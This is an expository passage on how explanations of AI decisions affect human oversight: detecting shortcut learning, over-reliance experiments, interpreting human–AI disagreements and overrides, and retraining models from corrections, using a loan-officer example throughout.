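The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it, often nearly as much, when the network did not. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag more closely in the network that didn't rely on the tag than in the one that did. To tell whether a network relied on the tag, a developer who saw such a map would need to remove the tag and rerun the network, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. With the blurred background, all four methods did poorly at revealing the shortcut, even when the blur was present.

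An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may examine only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no useful warning in this case. Their scores support this most clearly for guided backpropagation, whose maps for the faulty and sound networks were fairly similar (0.64 to 0.75 across the three tasks). The other methods' maps were less similar (0.32 to 0.42), but an engineer usually has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

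Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it can't test for a concept nobody has thought of. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It helped only if the user started from an image containing the cue.

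The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. Among participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, each of the three kinds of explanation tested lowered the median to 3. This suggests the explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

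The discovery of the horse tag is consistent with this result, even though nobody had suspected the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at photographs that contained it. When a fifth of the horse photographs have the tag, a developer who examines ten at random has about an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. If one photograph in a hundred had it, that chance would be about 10%. Developers are therefore more likely to find an unsuspected shortcut if it is common and visible than if it is rare or subtle.

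Later results are mixed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a patch to a growing share of the dog photographs in a training set. The network increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and the explanations increasingly pointed to the patch. But this was easier than finding an unknown shortcut, because the researchers knew about the patch and put it in the test images.

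Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in harder conditions, with little data and very few images in which the cue did not match the correct label. It performed poorly when the features were complex or these images were especially rare. They also describe programs that generate counterfactual images without anyone having to name the cue first. In their illustration, a program had to change a photograph until a classifier labelled the person as smiling. It made a watermark more visible and left the mouth unchanged. A person still has to notice what changed and recognise that it shouldn't affect the label.

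*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Its procedure looks for concepts that recur across many explanations of a sound classifier's decisions. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in different training sets, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The procedure clearly identified three of these but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that hadn't learned a shortcut. Five planted sounds are too few to show how often the procedure would find a shortcut that arose by accident, especially one made up of several weak cues.

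## Whether explanations help people catch wrong recommendations

A developer who doubts a heat map can run more tests, but a loan officer with a queue of applications usually has to decide from the recommendation, the explanation and the file. To find out whether the explanation helps loan officers reject bad recommendations, researchers have to count how often they reject them, because people can like an explanation, or feel more confident after reading it, without making better decisions.

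A person over-relies on an AI system when they follow wrong advice and under-relies on it when they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the goal as telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly. Under-reliance has received less attention, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that it can do as much harm as over-reliance.

### How an average hides both errors

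Suppose the lender's system is right about 80 of 100 applications. One loan officer follows every recommendation and gets 80 decisions right. Another follows 64 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones, which also makes 80. The first officer never catches an error. The second catches most of them but overturns 16 sound recommendations. For a decision with two options,

accuracy = q × F + (1 − q) × R

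where q is the share of recommendations that are right, F is the share of right recommendations that the person follows, and R is the share of wrong ones that they reject. If q is above one half, people become more accurate simply by following more often, whatever the advice. An explanation that only made them more compliant would therefore look like a success.

### Experiments with language-model advice

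*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with a written reason for each of the three verdicts. The first group was right 61.8% of the time and the second 66.9%.

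The second group followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). By the formula above, the same changes would have lowered accuracy if the advice had been right less than about 47% of the time. A lender's system could be right about most applicants but fall below that level for people whose postcodes are flagged by mistake. On average, participants would have scored higher by following the model every time, which would have given them 75%.

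The separate verdicts seem to have done more harm than the written reasons. Across all the groups, people rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without the reasons and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the separate verdicts lowered the rate from 41.9% to 35.8%.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered every question, and half its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

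In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and divided 80 people into four groups of 20. The AI was right on six of the questions. The table compares advice alone with advice that came with something extra.

| Experiment | What the researchers added | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected |
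|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | Separate verdicts and written reasons | 67.8% → 77.4% | 43.8% → 35.4% |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | Explanation | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | Links to sources | 67.2% → 73.4% | 21.8% → 31.8% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | Explanation by a language model | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

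Correction rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment were low partly because they chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong without help, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves. Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them follow its right answers more and its wrong answers less. People who got both an explanation and sources corrected only 23.1% of the wrong answers, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the sources.

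The exception is the LSAT experiment, where people who read the language model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 60% for the AI alone. Explanations written by human experts helped much less (55.5%). But each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, which suggests a mistake in at least one of them. Cohen and colleagues also ran a similar experiment with visual puzzles, where the language model's explanations did not improve accuracy. People who read them corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people who instead saw how probable the AI considered each option corrected 37.5%, although that difference could be due to chance.

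### What earlier experiments found

In many older experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made them follow it more often looked like an improvement. Bansal and colleagues avoided this in 2021 by using tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, including LSAT questions. Explanations, even those written by humans, made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Teams given explanations outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, but so did teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, according to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) by Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the 2021 study.

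Professional training doesn't necessarily help people catch wrong recommendations. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found that image explanations did not protect clinicians from the errors of a biased model. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without any explanation, the public also got it wrong 75.5% of the time and the tutors 66.0%. When the wrong answer came with written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

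In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further.

Studies have repeatedly found that people follow wrong advice as often, or more often, when it comes with an explanation. This holds for several kinds of task and for explanations from both people and language models. It isn't universal, since *The Decision to Verify* mentions a study in which people kept rejecting correct predictions despite the explanations.

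### Why people accept wrong advice that comes with reasons

People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment rated, from 1 to 7, how well the AI system Theta justified its answers. Explained answers averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. When Theta was wrong, explanations also made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. People wanted to ask one about 65.3% of the wrong answers given without an explanation or sources, and 27.6% of those given with an explanation.

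Seeing that two kinds of evidence agree can have the same effect. In the car experiment, people followed the advice more when they could see that the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. But the researchers had made the advice right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right.

Another cause is the effort of checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many will just accept the answer. They tested this with 114 people who solved large mazes with an AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often when the reward for a correct answer was 50 cents than when it was one cent. In Kim and colleagues'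 experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. A loan officer judged only by how many files they close has a similar reason not to check.

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed 316 people explanations of an AI's scores for applicants who wanted a higher credit card limit. They then asked questions, some of which the explanation couldn't answer, and let people respond "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only feature attributions answered 67.6% of questions correctly when the explanation contained the information, but when it didn't, they recognised this only 28.7% of the time. In interviews beforehand, one person concluded that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and the applicant should increase them.

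A reader could easily make a similar mistake with the refused loan applicant's Shapley value of −15 for debt, because cutting the debt to the reference level would gain 20 points, not 15. Xuan and colleagues built a chat assistant that told people when the explanation couldn't answer their question and then showed them an explanation that could. People who had practised with it recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions about feature attributions. The study measured understanding but didn't test whether they would make better decisions about applicants.

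### When an explanation makes the answer easier to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. For example, checking whether a highlighted route through a large maze crosses a wall takes much less time than solving the maze. The routes are useful even if the AI is often wrong, because the person can discard the bad ones and solve only those mazes themselves.

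Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes in five maze-solving experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, people who saw the suggested route highlighted followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw only the suggested exit. In the small and medium mazes, the researchers found no clear difference. Giving the route in words ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace onto the maze themselves, did not help either. In a group of 15 people whose highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, no one followed a wrong suggestion.

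These results fit the theory closely, but they come from one research team and one artificial task. The experimenters also made every wrong route pass through a wall, so there was always a visible mistake to find, whereas an explanation of a wrong refusal may contain nothing that looks wrong.

Fok and Weld looked for the same pattern in 29 published results. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of these, the person and AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, and in the other three they did so even without explanations. In all five results where verification was possible, the team outperformed both. However, Fok and Weld sorted the results knowing how each had turned out, and they say that verification is a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgement. They classed the explanations of LSAT questions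 in Bansal and colleagues' study as not allowing verification, yet Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit from explanations on the same kind of question. The newer language model may have written arguments that are easier to check against the question, or the result may not replicate in a larger experiment.

Sources, like the highlighted route, let a person check the answer. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

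Fok and Weld list lending among the tasks that don't allow verification. No explanation can show an officer whether the applicant will repay, but it can make part of the decision checkable. An officer who learns that the postcode flag lowered the applicant's score by 25 points can check the address and the date of the list in a few minutes. The explanation has to be faithful for this to work, because one that mentioned only the debt would give the officer no reason to look up the flag. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves decisions, and they are right about mazes, where a valid route proves the answer however the AI found it.

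### Answering before seeing the advice

Some designs make people think about the case before they see the AI's answer, because people who see the answer first may start from it and adjust too little. Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of forcing people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people then followed fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which may discourage employers from adopting those designs.

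In the first of Cohen and colleagues' three experiments, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. The 27 participants solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They could change their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

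The researchers had told everyone that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and people would have done far better by following it. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, each extra point of confidence in that answer lowered the odds of switching by about 42%. Committing to an answer first may therefore make people more likely to keep wrong answers as well as right ones. The experiment can't show how large this effect is, because no comparison group saw the AI's answer from the start.

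A lender would have to decide whether it costs more to accept the system's wrong recommendations or to reject its right ones. Asking loan officers for their own view before they see the recommendation could help if they approve nearly everything the system approves, but it could make matters worse if they already reject much of its good advice.

### Showing evidence on both sides

An explanation usually supports the answer the system has already given. In an alternative called evaluative AI, the system sets out the evidence for and against each option and lets the person weigh it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups evaluative AI with forcing designs because both encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves.

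The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for verification. In half the car listings, the photographs and the specifications supported opposite verdicts, and some participants could read a written case for each verdict. Seeing the conflict did not change their decisions. But they also saw the model's overall verdict, so they could settle the conflict by accepting it.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.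 An earlier fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, with 16 people per condition, also found that inconsistent explanations could reduce over-reliance.

Anyone could spot the contradiction about Brazil by comparing two numbers, whereas the car buyers had to judge whether a good photograph outweighed a high mileage. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the reliability of the advice.

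## What a person's disagreement reveals

The researchers who ran the reliance experiments knew which advice was wrong, so they could tell whether people were right to reject it. When a loan officer wants to approve someone the system would refuse, the lender usually can't tell which of them is right. Their disagreement is still a reason to review the case, and simple arithmetic shows how strong a reason.

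### 220 disagreements in 1,000 cases

Suppose the system and an officer judge the same 1,000 applications without seeing each other's answers. Each application has one right answer, approve or refuse. The system is right 90% of the time and the officer 85%. Their errors are independent, so the officer is just as likely to be wrong when the system is right as when it is wrong.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
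|---|---|---|
| System right | 765 | 135 |
| System wrong | 85 | 15 |

The system and the officer disagree about 220 applications. The system is wrong about 85 of these and the officer about 135. Both are wrong about another 15, but nobody notices because there are only two possible answers, so they agree.

If m is the system's error rate and h the officer's, the share of disagreements in which the system is wrong is

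m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

which here is 39%. A disagreement therefore raises the chance of a system error from 10% to 39%, which justifies a second look but not a reversal. The share passes one half only if the person is more accurate than the system.

Now suppose the officer is short of time and accepts every second recommendation without opening the file. The officer cannot disagree in those 500 cases. In the other 500, the officer disagrees about 110 times, and these disagreements reveal only 42 or 43 of the system's 100 errors. The disagreement rate has halved, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the system.

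Real errors also tend to overlap more than this. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists' assessments rose and fell with an AI system's, even among patients with the same correct diagnosis and when the radiologists hadn't seen its predictions. Both were reading the same X-rays. If the officer shared 60 of the system's errors instead of 15, the two would disagree in 130 cases, and the system would be wrong in only 40 of them.

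A lender that retrained its system on every override would treat the officer's answer as correct each time. If the officer opened every file and made errors independently of the system's, the overrides would fix 85 answers and spoil 135. The new training data would then be right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the system's own answers. If the officer opened only half the files, the data would be 87.5% right, but only because the officer had copied the system's answers in the other half. The 57 or 58 errors that stayed hidden would look as if a person had confirmed them. Some of an officer's random mistakes may cancel out over many cases, but the system would learn any consistent ones, such as a habit of underrating self-employed applicants.

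### Overrides at work

Some people are much better at choosing when to disagree than the officer in this example. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. A software fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's records, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 referrals.

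The highest-risk cases carried a label that required staff to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with this label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The results of the visits supported their judgement. Of the families visited in that range, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

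The staff had an advantage because they could see the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The correct score is only what the model would have produced from the right data, so the study shows that people can catch bad inputs but gives much less evidence about whether they would catch a fault in the model itself.

Bail judges did far worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large US city where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. By law, the judges must consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

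A judge might override the algorithm because they want to release more people in general, or because they disagree about which defendants are risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

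The better judges and the others overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so counting overrides would not tell the two groups apart. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats this as suggestive evidence because the sample of judges is small.

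A person's disagreement with an AI deserves more weight when they can point to relevant information the system didn't have. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 227 radiologists assessed X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Seeing a patient's clinical history, which the AI never used, reduced their average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists moved towards the predictions but gave them too little weight, and treated them as independent of their own assessments. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was unsure.

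### Outcomes that nobody observes

Waiting for the outcome would settle many disagreements, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its records will therefore include loans that officers wrongly approved against the system's recommendation, but won't reveal which applicants officers wrongly refused.

The same problem arises with judges, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed that all detained defendants would have committed misconduct or that none would have.

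They narrowed this range by comparing judges, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants at or below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. Extending this trend in a straight line to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18% if the algorithm released everyone in that group and no one else. The method depends on random assignment and on the trend continuing in the same way, although many judges already release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line doesn't have to extend far.

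A lender could assign applications to officers at random and make the same calculation. It could also lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, accepting some defaults in exchange for the information. A child-welfare agency could hardly do the equivalent, which would mean ignoring a random sample of serious calls.

Independent review is the usual substitute when outcomes are missing. Most of the chest conditions in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist only for selected patients. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient without seeing the AI's predictions, averaged their probabilities, and counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. Other reasonable definitions of the right answer agreed with this one in at least 88.9% of cases, so the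 choice of definition could change who counted as right in up to one case in nine.

### Sorting a disagreement

Suppose an officer wants to approve the applicant with the flagged postcode who scored 30. The lender can work through the possible causes of the disagreement in the order below, which puts the easiest checks first.

| Possible cause | How to check | What to do if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
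| Wrong or missing input | Compare the data with the applicant's documents, correct them and run the system again | Fix the record and find out how the error got in |
| Information only the person had | Ask what the officer knew that the system didn't, and verify it | Decide this case on the fuller evidence, and consider collecting that fact from everyone |
| Different values or thresholds | Ask whether the officer would rank applicants differently or just approve more of them | Refer the question to whoever sets lending policy |
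| Model fault | Change the suspect input, run the system again and look for similar cases | Send the cases to a developer |
| Human error | Give the file to a second reviewer who sees neither answer | Keep the recommendation and tell the officer why |
| A truly uncertain case | See whether several independent reviewers split | Record it as uncertain and don't treat either answer as correct |

If the flag is a clerical error, or the officer has proof that the applicant paid off the whole debt yesterday, the corrected score is 55 and the system's recommendation matches the officer's. Neither case shows a fault in the rule, and retraining the system to approve people who score 30 would make it worse.

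An officer who would approve anyone scoring at least 30 is disputing how much risk the lender should take, not the system's estimate of that risk. Repayment records can show what that cutoff would cost, but not whether the cost is worth accepting. Mirsky and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, while conflicting interests may call for negotiation, and that people can rank values differently without anyone being wrong.

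When a loan officer overrides the model, it is hard to tell which of them made the error. A second reviewer who sides with the officer may have trained in the same office and share the officer's blind spot. Repayments by borrowers approved through overrides are useful evidence, but officers chose those borrowers because they looked promising, so they may repay more often than others with the same score.

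### Accepting the answer but rejecting the reason

An officer can also find a fault without disputing the recommendation. Suppose an applicant has a wrongly flagged postcode but would score only 20 without the flag. The officer agrees that the lender should refuse, but objects to the flag. If the lender records only final decisions, it counts this as agreement and loses the evidence about the flag. The horse classifier that relied on a source tag had the same kind of fault, and someone who checked only its labels would have confirmed most of them.

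The lender should therefore ask officers separately whether the answer is right and whether the reason is right. An officer who accepts the reason but rejects the answer probably wants a different threshold or thinks the feature should be weighted differently. An officer who rejects only the reason may have found an error that will cause wrong refusals among applicants whose scores are closer to 50.

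An objection to a reason counts against the system only if the explanation is faithful. If a language model writes that it rejected an applicant for lack of experience, and a recruiter replies that six years is enough, experience may not have affected the decision at all. An organization that collects these objections should also store objections to reasons separately from objections to answers, because the two call for different changes when they are used as training data.

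### What to record

The most valuable thing to record is what the person would have decided before seeing the recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. In *Who decides?*, an article about the research, McKay (2025) notes that the decisions changed even when the algorithm's risk predictions did not. The recommendations therefore caused some of the agreement between these judges and the algorithm.

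The lender could ask officers to commit to an answer on a random sample of files, since asking on every file would take time and might make them cling to their answers. Agarwal and colleagues went further in one part of their experiment, where each radiologist read the same patient's X-ray with and without the AI's prediction, at least two weeks apart.

The record also needs the officer's reason and, when it becomes known, the outcome. Without the evidence the officer saw, nobody can later tell a careless decision from a sensible one based on a bad file. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for workflows in which a person must approve an action that can't be undone. The design stores the evidence shown to the reviewer, the reviewer's identity, the time, the version of the policy in force and, if the reviewer edits something, the versions before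 and after. The researchers tested it only by replaying old records, not in a working approval system. In one set of translation records, they used it to trace extra disagreement to a single rule that let some text skip human review.

Override rates can change for reasons unrelated to the system, so it matters when each override happened. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Loan officers might likewise override less in the month before an audit.

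### Clusters of disagreement

One override is weak evidence about the system, but a group of them can show where to look for an error. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants live in postcodes that the lender added to its list of flagged postcodes last year. Officers disagree with the system on 45 of these applicants (45%) and on 175 of the other 900 (19%). If the disagreement rate is ordinary for postcodes that have been on the list for years, the error is more likely to be in the new entries than in the penalty itself.

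A developer can then remove the flag from the 45 applications and run them again. If 40 of the recommendations now match the officers' decisions, the flag explains most of the disagreement. To find out whether the officers were right, the developer would still have to check the default records behind the new entries.

The lender should also sort the same disagreements by officer. If one of ten officers accounts for 35 of the 45, the cause may be that officer's views about those neighbourhoods. *Man and machine* cites work by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that a defendant's age, race, employment and marital status all predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Retraining the algorithm on those departures could build the judges' preferences into it. Some clusters arise by chance, because anyone who divides the records in a hundred ways will find a few groups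 that stand out. A developer should check a suspicious cluster against new cases before changing anything.

The hotline's staff were investigating families with moderate scores unusually often when the records contained a history that the model had received as zeros. Sorting those decisions by which inputs disagreed with the records could have pointed to the database queries, rather than the model's weights, as the source of the faulty scores.

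### Choosing which cases people should review

Since people can't check everything, it seems natural to send them the cases where they are most likely to disagree with the system. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, found a better rule for a related problem. They assumed that an AI rates several aspects of a case and that a person has time to judge only a few. Under a linear model, the value of asking the person about aspect j is

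βⱼ² × Var(Hⱼ,⊥)

where Hⱼ,⊥ is the part of the person's judgement that the AI's ratings don't predict, Var is its variance, and βⱼ is how much the outcome changes with each unit of it.

Suppose a language model rates business-loan applications from 0 to 10 on two aspects, the business plan and stability of income. It always rates the business plan 3 points higher than a loan officer does, so the lender can subtract 3 and learns nothing more by asking the officer. For stability of income, the model gives every applicant a 5, while the officer gives half of them a 4 and the other half a 6. This disagreement is smaller, at 1 point, but asking the officer helps because nobody can predict its direction. If each point of stability changes the final score by 5, asking about it is worth 5² × 1 = 25, where 1 is the variance of the disagreement. Asking about the business plan is worth 0 because that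 disagreement never varies.

Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, using AI ratings and human judgements on ten aspects to predict each paper's average review score out of 10. With two human judgements per paper, choosing the aspects with the largest expected disagreement gave an average error 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than using their rule. That difference is substantial, because for one of the AI models, getting all ten human judgements reduced the error from about 0.70 to just under 0.50. Choosing aspects by importance alone often gave larger errors than choosing them at random.

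A language model inferred the human judgements in this test from old reviews, so the result needs confirming with real reviewers. The rule also chose aspects within a paper, not which papers a person should read. The same reasoning suggests that, when choosing which whole applications to review, the lender should consider how often officers disagree, how likely a review is to change the decision, and how much a wrong decision would cost. Agarwal and colleagues compared ways of assigning whole cases and concluded that most should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its prediction, unless radiologists could learn to combine the prediction properly with their own assessment.

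Any such rule leaves some cases without human review, and it can keep missing the same kind of problem. Tan and colleagues' rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. They recommend that people judge certain aspects whatever the rule selects, and fully review a random sample of cases. A random sample would also help the lender find errors that disagreement can't reveal. When the officer opens every file, 15 of the 780 agreed decisions are wrong, so an accurate audit of 100 of them would find about two errors. When the officer opens only half the files, an audit of the same size would find six or seven.

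## Retraining the system from corrections

If the lender finds that last year's additions to its list of flagged postcodes are wrong, a developer can delete them without changing the rest of the loan rule. If the lender had instead trained a neural network on its old decisions, there would be no list to edit, and the developer would have to train the network further on people's corrections. The retrained network could match every correction and still have the fault.

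### Why corrected answers may not be enough

Suppose every picture of a horse in a set of training photographs has a source tag and no other picture does. A simple classifier uses two cues. The cue h is +1 if the picture contains a horse and −1 if not, and t is +1 if it contains a tag and −1 if not.

score = a × h + b × t

The score should be +1 for a horse and −1 for anything else. The two cues always agree in training, so every pair of weights with a + b = 1 fits all the training pictures, including weights of 1 and 0, and weights of 0 and 1, which ignore the horse. If training starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps, they both end at 0.5 because they get the same adjustment at each step. A horse without a tag then scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 instead of 1.

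More pictures with correct labels won't help as long as the tag appears in every horse picture, since they fit all the same weights. Someone who has seen that the classifier uses the tag can add a penalty on its weight:

loss = (1 − a − b)² + λb²

For any λ above zero, only a = 1 and b = 0 make the loss zero. Adding one picture of a horse without a tag would give the same weights, because it requires a − b = 1 in addition to a + b = 1.

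An officer's override is ambiguous in the same way. If the officer approves the applicant who scored 30, the developer can add the file to the training data with the answer "approve". The network could fit that answer by giving more weight to income, giving less weight to debt or the flag, or becoming more lenient with everyone. The officer may have objected only to the flag, but the answer "approve" doesn't include that reason.

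### Explanatory interactive learning

In ordinary active learning, a program chooses the unlabelled cases it would gain most from and asks a person to label them. The person never sees why the model answers as it does. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, added explanations to this process and called the result explanatory interactive learning. It works as a loop:

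1. Train a model on the cases that already have labels.
2. Choose an unlabelled case, often one the model is unsure about.
3. Show a person the case, the model's answer and an explanation of that answer.
4. Let the person correct the answer, or mark parts of the explanation that shouldn't count.
5. Turn the corrections into training material and retrain the model.
6. Repeat until time runs out or the model is good enough.

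If the system's answer is wrong, the person supplies the right one. If the answer is right but the reason for it is wrong, they mark the reason as wrong. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) describes this feedback on explanations as the main addition to active learning.

Teso and Kersting assume that a wrong answer always comes with a wrong explanation, and they don't ask anyone to correct the explanation in that case. A lender should ask anyway, because an officer may agree that debt matters but think the threshold is too strict, and the loop they describe has no place to record that.

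### Turning a wrong reason into new examples

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, uses LIME to explain the system's answers. For each part of a case that a person marks as irrelevant, the program creates new training examples by making several copies of the case, altering that part in each copy and keeping the label. If a horse picture has a tag in the corner, for example, the program might fill the corner with random pixels and still label the copy "horse".

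The alteration has to break the link between the cue and the answer. Teso and Kersting suggest, as one option, copying the marked part from another example of the same class. This would be useless if every horse picture had a tag, because it would replace one tag with another.

They tested the idea on 70,000 pictures of clothing. The shade of a small patch in one corner indicated the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a network got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%.

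These corrections came from a simulated person who marked every wrong part without mistakes, and the researchers applied them to every training picture. In practice, a developer who knew about the patch could write a program to alter it in every picture, but a reviewer who goes through pictures one at a time would correct only a small share of them.

The model also has to be able to learn the intended rule. On small artificial images where two rules always gave the same answer, the altered copies steered one kind of classifier towards whichever rule the researchers chose. The copies had little effect on another kind, which tended to spread its weights over many pixels.

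### Penalising the use of a feature

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, left the training examples alone and changed the loss function:

L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ
+ λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²
+ λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

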